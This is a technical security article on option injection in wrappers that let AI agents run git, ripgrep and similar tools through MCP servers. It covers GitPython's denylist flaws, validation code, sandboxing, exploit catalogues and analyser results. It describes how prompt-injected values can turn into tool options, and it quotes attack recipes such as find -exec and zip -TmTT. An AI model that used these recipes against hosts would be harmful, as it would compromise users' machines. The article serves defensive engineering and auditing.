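A denylist works only if it contains every dangerous option, matches every spelling the tool accepts, and covers every call. This is hard with git because each command has its own options, the same letter can mean different things in different commands, and a new version can add an option that isn't on the list yet.

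Mistakes in a denylist are also hard to notice. If the list misses an option, everything still works and the tests pass, so someone has to look for the gap to find it.

### Would the proposed repairs work?

OSV's advisory on shortened options proposes three repairs and treats any one of them as enough. The advisories on hidden options propose a fourth.

With **prefix matching**, the guard would refuse any name that is the beginning of a blocked one, such as `upload-p`, so it wouldn't have to work out whether git considers the short form unique. This would stop shortened names but cause some false alarms. For example, a guard that removes the dashes first would refuse `-u` in `git fetch`, where it is unrelated to `--upload-pack`. Prefix matching wouldn't fix the other flaws in the table.

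Docker's and Fluid Attacks' advisories suggest checking the finished list of arguments (argv). GitPython would then inspect the same strings that git receives, after any changes it had made to names, spaces and values. That would have stopped both flaws of April 2026 and both flaws that hid an option behind `-n`, provided the guard could also read joined options. If GitPython ran the check in the one place where it starts git, no function could skip it.

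A guard that blocks forbidden options would need a complete list of them and would have to recognize their shortened forms. It would also have to distinguish options from values. In `git tag -m MESSAGE`, a message that begins with `--file` is only text, but a guard that treats it as an option would refuse it. If an application has a good reason to use one blocked option, it has to switch off the check for the whole call, which also removes protection against the others.

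With an allowlist, the guard would accept only the option names on a list. It would reject shortened names, `--template`, `--contents` and any option git adds later, because they aren't on the list. An option missing from the list by mistake would inconvenience users, who would report it, but it wouldn't create a security flaw.

An allowlist can still fail if it inspects the wrong text. `-n` is a reasonable entry for `clone`, so a guard that checked only option names would have let through the option hidden in its value. Every function would also have to use the allowlist. For a library as general as GitPython, adopting one would take a lot of work and break programs that use unlisted options. Such a change would fit best in a new major version. GitPython has been asking for comments on a version 4 since 3.1.53, but it is unclear from the changelog whether that version replaces the denylist.

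The same OSV advisory suggests passing the `--end-of-options` marker to git. This can't fix the flaw that the advisory describes, because the attacker's option is a keyword option, and GitPython has to put those before the marker for them to work. The marker also doesn't stop git from accepting shortened option names. It is a good fix for `iter_commits` and `blame`, where the attacker's text is a revision and GitPython can put it after the marker.

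### Who is exposed

These flaws expose only some of the programs that use GitPython. OSV's advisory describes the guard as a defence-in-depth control, a second line of protection behind the application's own checks. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-67323* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, states that an application has to pass on an attacker's arguments for an attack to work. GCVE's examples of such applications are websites that let users configure how a repository is imported and build systems that take git options from a settings file.

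GitLab gives the joined-option flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-67324* (2026) gives it 9.8. Both scores assume an application that passes on options from outside, so they don't show how likely an attack is and don't apply to a program that never does this.

One GitHub user, manus-use, reported the two flaws that let an attacker hide an option behind `-n` and the one in `Commit.count`. A less popular library with a similar denylist could have just as many gaps but no advisories if nobody has looked.

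Most tool servers hard-code the option names and let the model supply only values. A prompt injection then can't choose an option name, so it can't use underscores, shortened names or options missing from the list. It could do so through a function that has a parameter for extra options, like the one in CAI.

The flaws in `iter_commits` and `blame` need much less. A function that accepts a branch name from the model and passes it on as a revision is enough. Two of the newest entries in GitLab's list are of this kind, and the list gives no fixed version for either:

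- `Remote.pull` checks keyword options but not the refspec, the argument that names the branches to fetch. GitPython puts the refspec after `--`, but the advisory still reports that an attacker can run commands. The likely reason is that `git pull` starts `git fetch` and doesn't pass the marker on.
- `Head.checkout` checks keyword options but not the branch name, which an attacker can use to read a file.

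In the second case, the branch name can come from the repository itself, so a program could be exposed without accepting any user input. It would only have to clone a stranger's repository and check out the default branch, which is ordinary for a coding agent. Until a release fixes both cases, an application should check refspecs and branch names before passing them to GitPython and refuse any that begin with a dash.

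## How can a tool be written so that a value stays a value?

A general library such as GitPython has to accept almost any git option, but a wrapper for an agent usually has only a few jobs. Its author can therefore choose the options in advance and accept only values that make sense for each job. The small wrapper below searches a project's text with ripgrep and looks up a file's history with git. This first version has no shell, but little else protects it:

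```python
def search_text(pattern, folder, options=""):
    return run(["rg", "-n"] + options.split() + [pattern, folder])

def file_history(revision, path, options=""):
    return run(["git", "log"] + options.split() + [revision, path])
```

`run` starts a program from a list of arguments and returns its output. The model can put any options in `options`, and the program can parse each of the other four values as an option if it starts with a dash.

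### Typed parameters and fixed options

The author probably added `options` so that an agent could ignore case or ask for a shorter history. Separate parameters can offer the same choices:

```python
def search_text(pattern: str, folder: Literal["notes", "docs"],
                ignore_case: bool = False, context: int = 0): ...

def file_history(revision: str, path: str, max_count: int = 20): ...
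```

`Literal` limits `folder` to two names. Python doesn't enforce these declarations at runtime, so the function has to check the values itself unless the server's framework does.

The options now go in the code:

```python
args = ["rg", "--no-config", "--fixed-strings", "--line-number",
        f"--context={context}"]
if ignore_case:
    args.append("--ignore-case")
```

`ignore_case` only controls whether a fixed string goes into the list. GitLab likewise requires programmers working on Gitaly, the service that runs git on its servers, to write option names as constants, because joining `"-a"` to a variable allows injection and a variable on its own is hard to audit.

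`--no-config` makes ripgrep ignore its configuration file, which could contain `--pre`. `--fixed-strings` makes it treat the pattern as plain text rather than a regular expression. Both options are spelled out in full, as Git's manual recommends for scripts, because a later version of a tool could add an option that makes a shortened name ambiguous.

The model can no longer pass options through a dedicated parameter, and no value can split into several arguments. But `pattern`, `revision` and `path` can still start with a dash. The fixed options don't cancel an injected one either. According to ripgrep's manual, the last of two conflicting options takes effect, so a `--pre` injected after a fixed `--no-pre` would override it.

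Some agents let the model write whole command lines but check only the program's name, so they allow every option the program accepts.

### Checking what a value means

A value can have the right type and still be wrong. A `max_count` of -1 would make git show the whole history, and a `context` of 100,000 would make ripgrep return entire files for a single match. Both numbers need a range, such as 1 to 100 for `max_count` and 0 to 10 for `context`.

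The function only has to compare the value of `folder` with the two allowed names. A project with too many folders to list needs a check on the path instead. *shell commands*, a copy of GitLab's guidelines for its developers, recommends joining the value to the permitted folder and comparing the result with its absolute form. If they differ, the value contains something like `..`, which could lead out of the folder. That comparison doesn't detect a symbolic link, a file system entry that points elsewhere. Python's `Path.resolve()` follows such links, so the wrapper can then check the real destination. The resolved path also starts with a slash, so ripgrep can't read it as an option.

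Even a path inside the project may be one that the search was supposed to skip. ripgrep searches files listed in `.gitignore` if the command line names them explicitly. A short list of folders avoids this problem.

A revision is harder to check because git accepts so many forms. Git's manual includes `main@{yesterday}`, which means the state of `main` a day ago, and `:/fix`, which finds a commit by searching commit messages. It would be a mistake to try to describe all of these in a regular expression. The wrapper can ask git to look up the value and return a full hash:

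```python
def resolve_commit(revision):
    if revision.startswith("-"):
        raise ValueError("a revision cannot start with a dash")
    output = run(["git", "rev-parse", "--verify", "--end-of-options",
                  revision + "^{commit}"]).strip()
    if not re.fullmatch("[0-9a-f]{40}|[0-9a-f]{64}", output):
        raise ValueError("the value does not name one commit")
    return output
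```

`--verify` makes git require exactly one object, and `^{commit}` makes it check that the object exists and resolves to a commit. Without that suffix, git accepts any well-formed full hash, even one that isn't in the repository. Hashes have 64 digits instead of 40 in repositories that use the newer SHA-256 format.

The last check is needed because git also accepts `^main`, which means "leave out the commits in `main`", and returns the hash of `main` with a caret in front. The regular expression rejects that output.

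`git log` now receives only the hash, not the model's text. This is a little safer than the fix in mcp-server-git, which still passes the original text to git after the lookup and so depends on its leading-dash check. Even without that check, git in this version would turn a branch name that looks like an option into a harmless hash.

The lookup requires Git 2.30 or later, because earlier versions of `git rev-parse` don't support `--end-of-options`. *end of options* notes that Ubuntu 20.04, which has extended support until 2030, comes with Git 2.25.1. On that system the lookup would fail even for ordinary branch names, so the tool's author would notice quickly.

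If a function only needs to accept full hashes, it can check the format without a lookup, as pnpm does now. The check has to cover the whole value. In Ruby, `^` and `$` match the start and end of any line, so a value with a valid hash on its second line could pass with anything on its first. GitLab's guidelines tell Ruby programmers to use `\A` and `\z` instead. In Python, `re.fullmatch` checks the whole value.

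Neither function connects to another machine, but a third might fetch new commits. It could accept a short name such as `origin` and look up the address in a table that the wrapper's author wrote, so the model could choose only among known hosts. mcp-ssh similarly requires each alias to appear in the user's own ssh files.

These checks don't test whether a valid value is sensible. `resolve_commit` accepts a commit from any branch, including a branch the user would rather not show to an agent, and only a list of permitted branches would prevent that.

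### Joined values and markers

The finished functions attach each option's value to its name and put a marker before the operands:

```python
def search_text(pattern, folder, ignore_case=False, context=0):
    if folder not in ("notes", "docs"):
        raise ValueError("unknown folder")
    if not 0 <= context <= 10:
        raise ValueError("context must be from 0 to 10")
    args = ["rg", "--no-config", "--fixed-strings", "--line-number",
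            f"--context={context}"]
    if ignore_case:
        args.append("--ignore-case")
    return run(args + [f"--regexp={pattern}", "--", folder])

def file_history(revision, path, max_count=20):
    if not 1 <= max_count <= 100:
        raise ValueError("max_count must be from 1 to 100")
    commit = resolve_commit(revision)
    return run(["git", "--literal-pathspecs", "log",
                f"--max-count={max_count}", "--end-of-options",
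                commit, "--", path])
```

Git's manual calls `--max-count=20` the "stuck form" and recommends it for scripts. In ripgrep, `--regexp=` likewise keeps the pattern attached to its option.

The marker protects `path`, which can legitimately start with a dash. The other markers are a backup, since the checks already ensure that `commit` is a hash and `folder` is one of two fixed names. They have no downside, and they would still protect the command if someone later removed one of the checks.

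*Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, an article from the security company Trail of Bits, recommends a similar ripgrep command with fixed options, including `-F` (`--fixed-strings`), followed by `--` and the pattern. That works equally well here, though `--regexp=` has the small advantage that nobody can break it by moving the `--`.

### Searching for `-exec`

One line of code could refuse every value that starts with a dash, for all parameters, but this simpler rule would damage the search function. A user may well ask where the documentation mentions find's `-exec` option. If the function returned an error, the model would probably try `exec` instead and also get every line containing "execute".

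The finished function handles the request without a special case:

```
argv[0]  rg
argv[1]  --no-config
argv[2]  --fixed-strings
argv[3]  --line-number
argv[4]  --context=0
argv[5]  --regexp=-exec
argv[6]  --
argv[7]  docs
```

ripgrep searches `docs` for the text `-exec`. A search for `--help` works in the same way.

So whether to refuse a leading dash depends on the parameter:

| Parameter | Refuse a leading dash? | Reason |
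|---|---|---|
| `pattern` | No | People search for options, and `--regexp=` makes this safe |
| `path` | No | A file can have such a name, and the marker makes it safe |
| `revision` | Yes | `git branch` rejects such names, so users almost never need them |
| `folder` | Not needed | Only two values are possible |
| A host name | Yes | No ordinary host name starts with a dash |

Branch names rarely start with a dash. When one does, the agent can still give the commit's hash or put `refs/heads/` before the name.

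### The same rules in a larger program

Two functions are easy to review, but a program with hundreds of git calls needs a way to enforce these rules. GitLab faced this problem in Gitaly after several attacks on how it started git. Its developers had fixed each flaw separately, but GitLab's *Go-based Git command DSL* warned that more could emerge and proposed a strict policy for how Gitaly forms commands.

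Gitaly represents a git command as a data type with separate fields for the command's parts. According to its documentation, `Flags` holds options, `Args` holds arguments that must not start with a dash, and `PostSepArgs` holds arguments that Gitaly places after `--`. The programmer chooses a field for each value, and the code that builds the command enforces that field's rule. The documentation recommends `PostSepArgs` for user-controlled text. That works for paths, but in a command like `git log` a revision can't go after `--`, so it has to go in `Args` and pass the dash check.

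Trail of Bits recommends a similar arrangement for agents, in which each command-line tool has one function that validates the input before anything runs. This helps only if the tool can't be started any other way. Missing calls to validation code caused a large part of GitPython's problems.

### Using a library or writing the code

Option injection needs a program that parses a list of arguments. A function that does the work itself has no such list. For a small set of notes, the search takes only a few lines of Python:

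```python
def search_text(pattern, folder):
    if folder not in ("notes", "docs"):
        raise ValueError("unknown folder")
    matches = []
    for path in sorted((PROJECT / folder).rglob("*.md")):
        if path.is_symlink():
            continue
        lines = path.read_text(errors="replace").splitlines()
        for number, line in enumerate(lines, 1):
            if pattern in line:
                matches.append(f"{path}:{number}:{line}")
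    return "\n".join(matches)
```

Here `--help` and `-exec` are just text. The checks on `folder` and for symbolic links are still necessary. Without the symbolic link check, a repository could contain a link called `notes/plan.md` that points to a private file elsewhere on the machine, and the function would return matching lines from that file. ripgrep skips symbolic links by default, so code that replaces it has to skip them too.

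This version is slower than ripgrep, ignores `.gitignore`, and searches only for plain text. Adding regular expressions would bring a new risk, because some patterns can make Python's standard engine run for a very long time. ripgrep's default engine guarantees that search time grows only in proportion to the amount of text.

A tool can read repositories without running git by using a library such as libgit2, gitoxide, go-git or dulwich. GitPython does not work this way, because it runs the git program. In the comparison of package managers in *end of options*, only Cargo and Poetry used a library by default, and both let users switch to git. Passwords may partly explain why tools still rely on git. Nix reads local repositories through libgit2 but runs git for downloads, because libgit2 doesn't support git's credential helpers, the programs that supply stored passwords.

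A library removes option injection only where it does the work itself instead of starting another program. go-git started the git program for local addresses, and OSV's *GHSA-v725-9546-7q7m* (2025) describes an option injection flaw in that part. Version 5.13.0 fixed it, but the entry lists no fix for version 4. gitoxide started ssh, and Debian's *CVE-2024-32884* reports that ssh could read the user name in a repository's address as an option. That attack also required a malicious file in the folder where the application was running. The essay mentions the go-git flaw but not the gitoxide one, so its claim that such libraries have no argument list to inject into is too broad. Before choosing a library, a developer should find out which operations make it start another program.

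Other risks stay even when no other program is involved:

- **Difficult input.** According to NVD's *CVE-2024-24575 Detail*, a specially written revision could send libgit2 into an endless loop. Gatica (2024), in *CVE-2024-24575 libgit2*, gives 1.6.5 and 1.7.2 as the fixed versions. A wrapper can stop a separate git process after ten seconds, but a loop inside a library may block the whole server.
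- **Leaked credentials.** GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Gix-Transport package* describes a flaw in which gitoxide followed a redirect to another host and sent the user's login details there.
- **Hostile repositories.** When git's developers fix a flaw in how git writes files from a repository, each library's developers have to make the same repair. libgit2 and JGit, a Java library, have both needed several rounds of such fixes.

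The Python version of the text search is probably the better choice if the folders are small. The case for using a library in the history lookup is weaker. That function runs one git command with fixed options and a resolved hash, so the risk is already small, and a library would add a large dependency.

### Restricting the process

The checks described so far are meant to keep a value from becoming an option. The author should also limit what the tool could do if one of them failed. Neither function needs to write files or use the network, so the process that runs them shouldn't be able to do either.

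A simple start is to run the tool under an account with few permissions. If the account can read the project but write nothing, an injected `--output` can't empty a file. By default, git refuses to run in a repository that belongs to a different user, so the administrator has to list the project under git's `safe.directory` setting for the new account.

The account also helps with a danger unrelated to arguments, which is that a repository's own configuration and hooks can make git run programs. `git clone` doesn't copy them, so Git's manual says it is generally safe to clone a stranger's repository and inspect it with `git log`. It isn't safe to run git in a repository that arrived as a zip file, because the archive can include the configuration. The ownership check doesn't help, because the user who unpacked the archive owns the files. The manual suggests first making a clean copy with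 `git clone --no-local`, ideally with an unprivileged user serving the original.

The wrapper can also control the environment in which its tools run:

```python
ENV = {
    "PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin",
    "GIT_CONFIG_SYSTEM": "/dev/null",
    "GIT_CONFIG_GLOBAL": "/srv/agent/gitconfig",
    "GIT_NO_LAZY_FETCH": "1",
    "GIT_ALLOW_PROTOCOL": "https",
}

def run(args):
    result = subprocess.run(
        args, cwd=PROJECT, env=ENV, stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL,
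        capture_output=True, text=True, errors="replace", timeout=10)
    if result.returncode not in (0, 1):
        raise RuntimeError(result.stderr)
    return result.stdout
```

The configuration lines replace the machine's and the user's settings with one small file, which can contain just the `safe.directory` entry. Git still reads the repository's own settings. `GIT_NO_LAZY_FETCH` matters for partial clones, which leave some data on the server until git needs it. Without this setting, even a history lookup could open a connection. `run` accepts an exit status of 1 because ripgrep returns it when it finds no match.

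A function that fetches commits can use `GIT_ALLOW_PROTOCOL` to limit which protocols Git accepts. By default, Git allows `http`, `https`, `git` and `ssh`, and refuses `ext`. It also allows local files unless a program sets `GIT_PROTOCOL_FROM_USER` to 0, which the manual recommends for programs that pass on untrusted addresses. That setting still allows ssh. Allowing only `https` is stricter, and an injected `--upload-pack` would then have no effect, because Git ignores that option over HTTPS and would refuse local and ssh addresses. `GIT_ALLOW_PROTOCOL` overrides Git's configuration, so an injected configuration setting can't restore the other protocols.

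Restricting network access can enforce the list of known hosts outside the wrapper, for example by blocking connections to every other address. Checking only the host name is not enough because the name can point to a harmless address during the check and to a private one when git connects. Gitaly avoids this by looking up the address once and making git connect to it.

A sandbox combines many of these limits by restricting which files, programs and connections a process can reach. Trail of Bits considers it the most effective defence and would use validating functions alone only where a sandbox isn't possible. It mentions containers, WebAssembly and operating system sandboxes such as Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux, both of which OpenAI's Codex uses.

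That order makes sense for limiting serious damage, since a sandbox also limits the harm from flaws that nobody has found yet. But the sandbox has to leave the agent enough access to do its work. If an agent may edit a project, an injected option can still delete that project's files from inside the sandbox. A sandbox also doesn't prevent wrong answers, such as a usage message that the model receives as search results.

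## How do catalogues such as GTFOBins help find these flaws?

Catalogues of risky options help a reviewer judge how much harm an injected option could do in a particular tool. They don't show whether a wrapper lets such an option through. To find that out, the reviewer has to read the wrapper's code, run a static analyser on it, or test it with values that begin with a dash.

### What GTFOBins records

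GTFOBins lists ordinary Unix programs that people can use to get around security restrictions on a badly configured machine. For example, an administrator might let a user run `find`, and nothing else, with administrator permissions. The entry for `find` explains how to use it to open a full shell.

Each entry lists which of eleven effects a program can have, with one or more recipes for each. Ten are things the program can do directly: start a shell, run a single command, open a shell over the network (in either direction), read, write, upload or download files, load a code library, and raise a user's privileges. The eleventh, "inherit", covers programs that open another program in the catalogue. For example, `apt-get changelog` opens the pager `less`, so a user can do anything there that `less` allows.

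Every recipe is also marked with the privilege settings in which it works:

- **Unprivileged:** any user can run it.
- **Sudo:** the user starts the program through sudo, which runs it as the administrator.
- **SUID:** the program's file has a permission bit that makes it run with its owner's permissions.
- **Capabilities:** the program holds particular permissions from the kernel, the core of the operating system.

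In the entry for find, GTFOBins gives this recipe for starting a shell, with the shell's name replaced here by `PROGRAM`:

```
find . -exec PROGRAM ; -quit
```

`-quit` stops `find` after the first file. The recipe is the same for an unprivileged user and for sudo, but the SUID version adds an argument that makes the shell keep its extra permissions.

The recipes assume someone who can already run the program and choose all its arguments, so an attacker who controls only the folder in a find wrapper can't use the find recipe. Other recipes need a terminal to type in or a file prepared beforehand. Some use no risky option. For example, the one for base64 encodes a file and decodes it again, which is useful only if base64 can read files that the user can't.

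The privilege settings matter less for option injection because the injected option runs with the tool server's permissions, which a stranger who wrote a web page didn't otherwise have. The settings do matter if the wrapper starts its tool through sudo.

### Lists made for option injection

Sonar, a company that makes code-checking software, publishes *argument injection vectors*, a list for researchers who control only part of a command line. Sonar describes the entries as intended features of the programs and asks readers not to request CVE numbers for them, since the flaw is in the software that passes the injected value to the program. In the talk *Won't you please, please --help me?*, Sonar researcher Chauchefoin (2023) says every entry must refer to a real case, such as an advisory or a published write-up.

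GTFOArgs, maintained by Joshua Rogers, has a similar purpose to GTFOBins and borrows its layout. Its introduction mentions options placed before the end-of-options marker and file names that a program reads as options after the shell expands a wildcard.

The archiving program zip shows why the assumption about control matters. Its `-T` option tests a new archive, and `-TT` names the command that does the testing. A person with the freedom that GTFOBins assumes can pass `-T`, `-TT` and a command as three arguments. In elFinder, a file manager for websites, an attacker controlled only the archive's name. Sonar's *Argument Injection Explained* points out that one argument was still enough, because short options can share a dash:

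```
Three arguments:   -T  -TT  PROGRAM
One argument:      -TmTT=PROGRAM
```

The `m` is a separate option, probably there to keep zip from misreading three `T`s in a row. elFinder put `./` before the names of the files to be archived but not before the archive's name. Version 2.1.59 fixed the flaw. GTFOArgs also lists zip, so a reviewer could have started from either of the specialised lists.

Chauchefoin also records that zip does not accept an end-of-options marker before the archive's name, so a wrapper needs the `./` prefix there. Mercurial (`hg`) looks for `--config` before it parses anything else, so in `hg log -r VALUE` it can read the value as a configuration option even though `-r` requires an argument. Joining the option and its value, as in `--rev=VALUE`, should avoid this. Specialised lists are probably most useful for collecting cases like these, which few people would guess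 from the general rules.

| | GTFOBins | Sonar | GTFOArgs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Every argument | Part of the command line | Part of the command line |
| Size | 52 names from `7z` to `busctl` alone | A repository of 69 KB | 26 programs |
| Latest known date | Commit on 15 January 2026 | Change on 27 January 2025, as of June 2025 | List as it stood in March 2026 |

The date for GTFOBins comes from Good First Issue, a site that tracks open-source projects. GitPedia's *GTFOBins.github.io* gives a later date, 17 June 2026, but that may reflect a change to the project's page rather than a new entry. Sonar's list, whose size and date come from Ecosyste.ms, seems to be the least active of the three. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / sonarsource / argument-injection-vectors issue stats* recorded 20 issues, none closed, and two contributions in the year to August 2025.

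### What a missing entry proves

A tool can be unsafe even if a catalogue has no entry for it. GTFOArgs has no entry for ripgrep or rsync, although ripgrep's `--pre` and rsync's `-e` both start programs. It also has no entry for the video downloader yt-dlp, although in August 2026 GCVE published a record of an option injection flaw in software that passes web addresses to yt-dlp. Sonar's rule about real cases makes its entries more reliable but also excludes options that nobody has written about yet.

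A catalogue is more useful for review than as a denylist. A reviewer needs only one entry that fits the wrapper to know that the flaw is serious. A denylist has to include every dangerous option in every spelling, and no catalogue is guaranteed to list them all.

One recipe covers only a small part of what a tool can do, as a detection rule from the security company Elastic shows. *Linux Restricted Shell Breakout via the find command*, which carries a GTFOBins tag, raises an alert when find starts `bash` or `sh` through `-exec` with a `;`. It wouldn't raise an alert for `-execdir`, a Python interpreter started by `-exec`, or `-delete`.

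If a tool has no entry, the reviewer has to read its manual and look for options that accept a program, a file or a configuration setting. This is only worth doing once the reviewer knows that the tool can interpret a supplied value as an option.

### Following a value through the code

A static analyser can look for the route by marking certain values as sources, following them through assignments and function calls, and reporting any that reach a sink, an operation where they could do harm. It stops following a value along a route when it reaches a sanitizer, a check that makes the value safe. In `search_notes`, the source would be `pattern` and the sink would be `subprocess.run`.

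GitHub's analyser, CodeQL, has a query for this kind of flaw in JavaScript and TypeScript. GitHub calls the flaw "second-order command injection", because the wrapper starts a harmless program that can then start another. GitHub's *Second order command injection* rates its severity at 7.0 and its precision as high, and includes the query in the standard set for code scanning. The example takes an address from a web request:

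```js
cp.execFile("git", ["ls-remote", remote]);
```

`git ls-remote` accepts `--upload-pack`, so the query reports this line. The repaired version accepts only addresses that start with `git@` or `https://`.

GitHub's *Module SecondOrderCommandInjection* lists what the query looks for:

| Part | What counts |
|---|---|
| Source | Data from a remote request, or a parameter of a function that a package exports |
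| Sink | An argument, or a list of arguments, passed to git or hg |
| Sanitizer | A test for a certain prefix, a test that rules out a leading `--`, or a call to `path.relative` |

The query's largest gap is in the sinks it covers. GitHub's *Class SecondOrderCommandInjection::ArgSink* still described the sink as git or hg in version 2.9.0 of the library, in August 2026. The query therefore misses a wrapper that passes an unchecked pattern to ripgrep, and similar wrappers for find, tar or ssh.

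Two of the sanitizers also look too permissive. One rules out `--` but still allows short options such as `-u`, which specifies a program in `git clone`. The other, `path.relative`, finds the path from one folder to another location. It doesn't remove a leading dash, so in Node.js `path.relative(".", "--help")` returns `--help`.

CodeQL's more general query doesn't fill the gap. Its JavaScript help page, GitHub's *Uncontrolled command line*, recommends replacing a shell command with a call that passes the file name to `wc`, a line-counting tool, in a list of arguments, and labels this version "GOOD". A file name of `--help` would still make `wc` print its usage message. This does little harm, but a developer who copies the pattern for tar or ripgrep gets a wrapper with a serious flaw and probably no further warning. GitHub labels the Python query of the same name CWE-88, so that label doesn't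 guarantee that a query recognizes a leading dash.

A search can also leave out some sources of input. Snyk, which sells code analysis, looked for option injection in packages that run git or hg. Its *argument injection when using git and mercurial* reports that the search excluded command-line projects and values from stored sources such as configuration files. Either exclusion would have ruled out the pnpm flaw, because pnpm is a command-line program and the value came from a lockfile.

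MCP servers are also difficult to analyse because an analyser has to know which functions a model can call, and servers can register them in many ways. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examined 100 servers written in JavaScript or TypeScript. Only 30 declared each function directly, while 44 sent all calls through a general handler that picks the function by name. An analyser that doesn't recognize the handler never marks the values the model supplies as sources.

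### Testing with a stand-in program

A test avoids most of these problems because it looks at the finished argument vector. The tester replaces the tool with a stand-in that records its arguments and does nothing else:

```python
#!/usr/bin/python3
import json, sys
with open("/tmp/argv.log", "a") as log:
    log.write(json.dumps(sys.argv) + "\n")
```

To test `search_notes`, the tester saves this as an executable file called `grep`, in a folder that comes first in the server's `PATH`. The next step is to call the function with the pattern `--argv-test`, which no real tool is likely to have as an option. The log then contains this line:

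```
["/tmp/standin/grep", "-n", "--argv-test", "notes.txt"]
```

The value is where grep looks for options, so the wrapper has the flaw. No real grep ran, so the test can't do damage even if the value is a valid option.

Each text parameter needs its own call, with ordinary values in the others. Otherwise one function check might reject the call before the value under test reaches the command line. A second value, `x --argv-test`, finds code that splits text at spaces, as `port_forward` did. The results are fairly easy to read:

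| What the log contains | What it means |
|---|---|
| `--argv-test` as its own argument, with no marker before it | A flaw, unless it is the required value of the option before it |
| `--argv-test` after a marker | Safe in most tools, but not as a starting folder in find |
| `--regexp=--argv-test` | Safe, because the value is joined to a harmless option |
| `x` and `--argv-test` as two arguments | A flaw, because the code splits the value |
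| Nothing new | The function refused the value, or failed for another reason |

The last result is ambiguous, so the tester should first check that an ordinary value reaches the stand-in. It may not, because the wrapper might start the tool by its full path or set its own `PATH`, as the `run` function does with its fixed environment. In that case, the tester has to change that setting for the test.

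Functions that run several commands need a different stand-in. For example, `file_history` first runs git to look up the revision, and it would stop there if the stand-in printed nothing. The stand-in can instead log the arguments and then run the real git, preferably in a disposable container. The same method works when one tool starts another, as when git starts ssh, if both have stand-ins.

Chauchefoin mentions two existing tools that automate parts of this, NCC Group's Argument Injection Hammer and Google's SystemSan. SystemSan watches the system calls of a program under test, so it doesn't depend on `PATH`. Chauchefoin had written support for argument injection in SystemSan, but in November 2023 the changes were still waiting for review.

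Testers can use the stand-in only on a machine they control, which rules it out for an outsider testing a remote server. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that 3,007 of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry (16%) offered a remote address but no package or source code. With the operator's permission, a tester can send `--help` and look for a usage message in the reply, but a reply without one doesn't prove the server is safe. Sonar says tests without access to the code miss this kind of flaw completely.

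### Results from automated audits

Hou and colleagues compared five analysers, including their own MCP-BiFlow, on 32 confirmed flaws in MCP servers. MCP-BiFlow recognizes the different ways of registering functions and uses a language model for unclear cases.

| Analyser | Flaws found, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| CodeQL | 1 |
| Semgrep | 8 |
| Snyk Code | 10 |
| MCPScan | 11 |
| MCP-BiFlow | 30 |

The 32 include the `git_diff` flaw in mcp-server-git, listed under file access. MCP-BiFlow found it, while CodeQL and Semgrep did not. This result is encouraging, but it is a single case of option injection. The comparison also can't measure false alarms, because every server in it was vulnerable.

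MCP-BiFlow produced false alarms when Hou and colleagues ran it on 15,452 repositories. Of the 549 candidates it reported, manual review confirmed 118, in 87 servers, and rejected the rest. The researchers caution that these numbers don't directly measure the analyser's precision, because they designed it to miss as little as possible and then applied strict standards in the final review.

At least 97 of the 118 confirmed flaws involved variants of Node.js's `exec`, which runs commands through a shell. In 21 of the rejected cases, reviewers decided that a local check made the shell command safe. If the check only quoted the value correctly, the value could still begin with a dash, so these cases are worth reviewing again.

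One confirmed flaw allowed shell injection but not option injection. A text editor server listed a folder by inserting its path into a shell command that ran find. The server required an absolute path, which begins with a slash, so find couldn't read it as part of an expression, but the shell could still interpret characters inside it.

*VIPER-MCP* combines CodeQL with language models that write prompts, send them to an agent and revise them until the agent triggers the flaw. In 39,884 repositories it found 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE numbers by May 2026. It reports a flaw only after an attack has had a visible effect, which helps explain why it raised no false alarms on 130 servers that experts had judged safe. Two earlier scanners had false alarm rates of 25% and 43%.

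VIPER-MCP missed 10 of 130 vulnerable servers (7.7%), while the other two scanners each missed at least 64%. But VIPER-MCP had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of those servers. If it found all of those again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or 16%, which is still far lower than the other scanners' miss rates on the full set.

VIPER-MCP already has most of what a test for option injection needs. While the server runs, VIPER-MCP records the arguments of each call that could start a program. However, its scoring is based on signs of shell injection, such as separators and redirection, so a recorded argument of `--help` would score low. Adding test values with a leading dash and checking where they end up looks like a modest change.

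Testing running servers has also found flaws, at a smaller scale. *Exposed by Design* fully tested 414 live servers, and 68 of its findings became registered GitHub advisories. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) used nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Its static analyser flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it couldn't parse JavaScript properly. Running the servers exposed the flaws in all seven.

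Audits done mainly by AI agents can cover more code, but they may need much more checking. In the Trend Micro study, only about 4% of the sampled reports described real flaws. The prompt matters too. One in *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis in Vulnerability Detection* (2024) includes an instruction to check whether code uses "safer API alternatives", such as lists of arguments. A model following this instruction could easily approve the original `search_notes`. To find option injection, the model should instead be instructed to consider, for every value in the list, what the tool would do if that value began with a dash.
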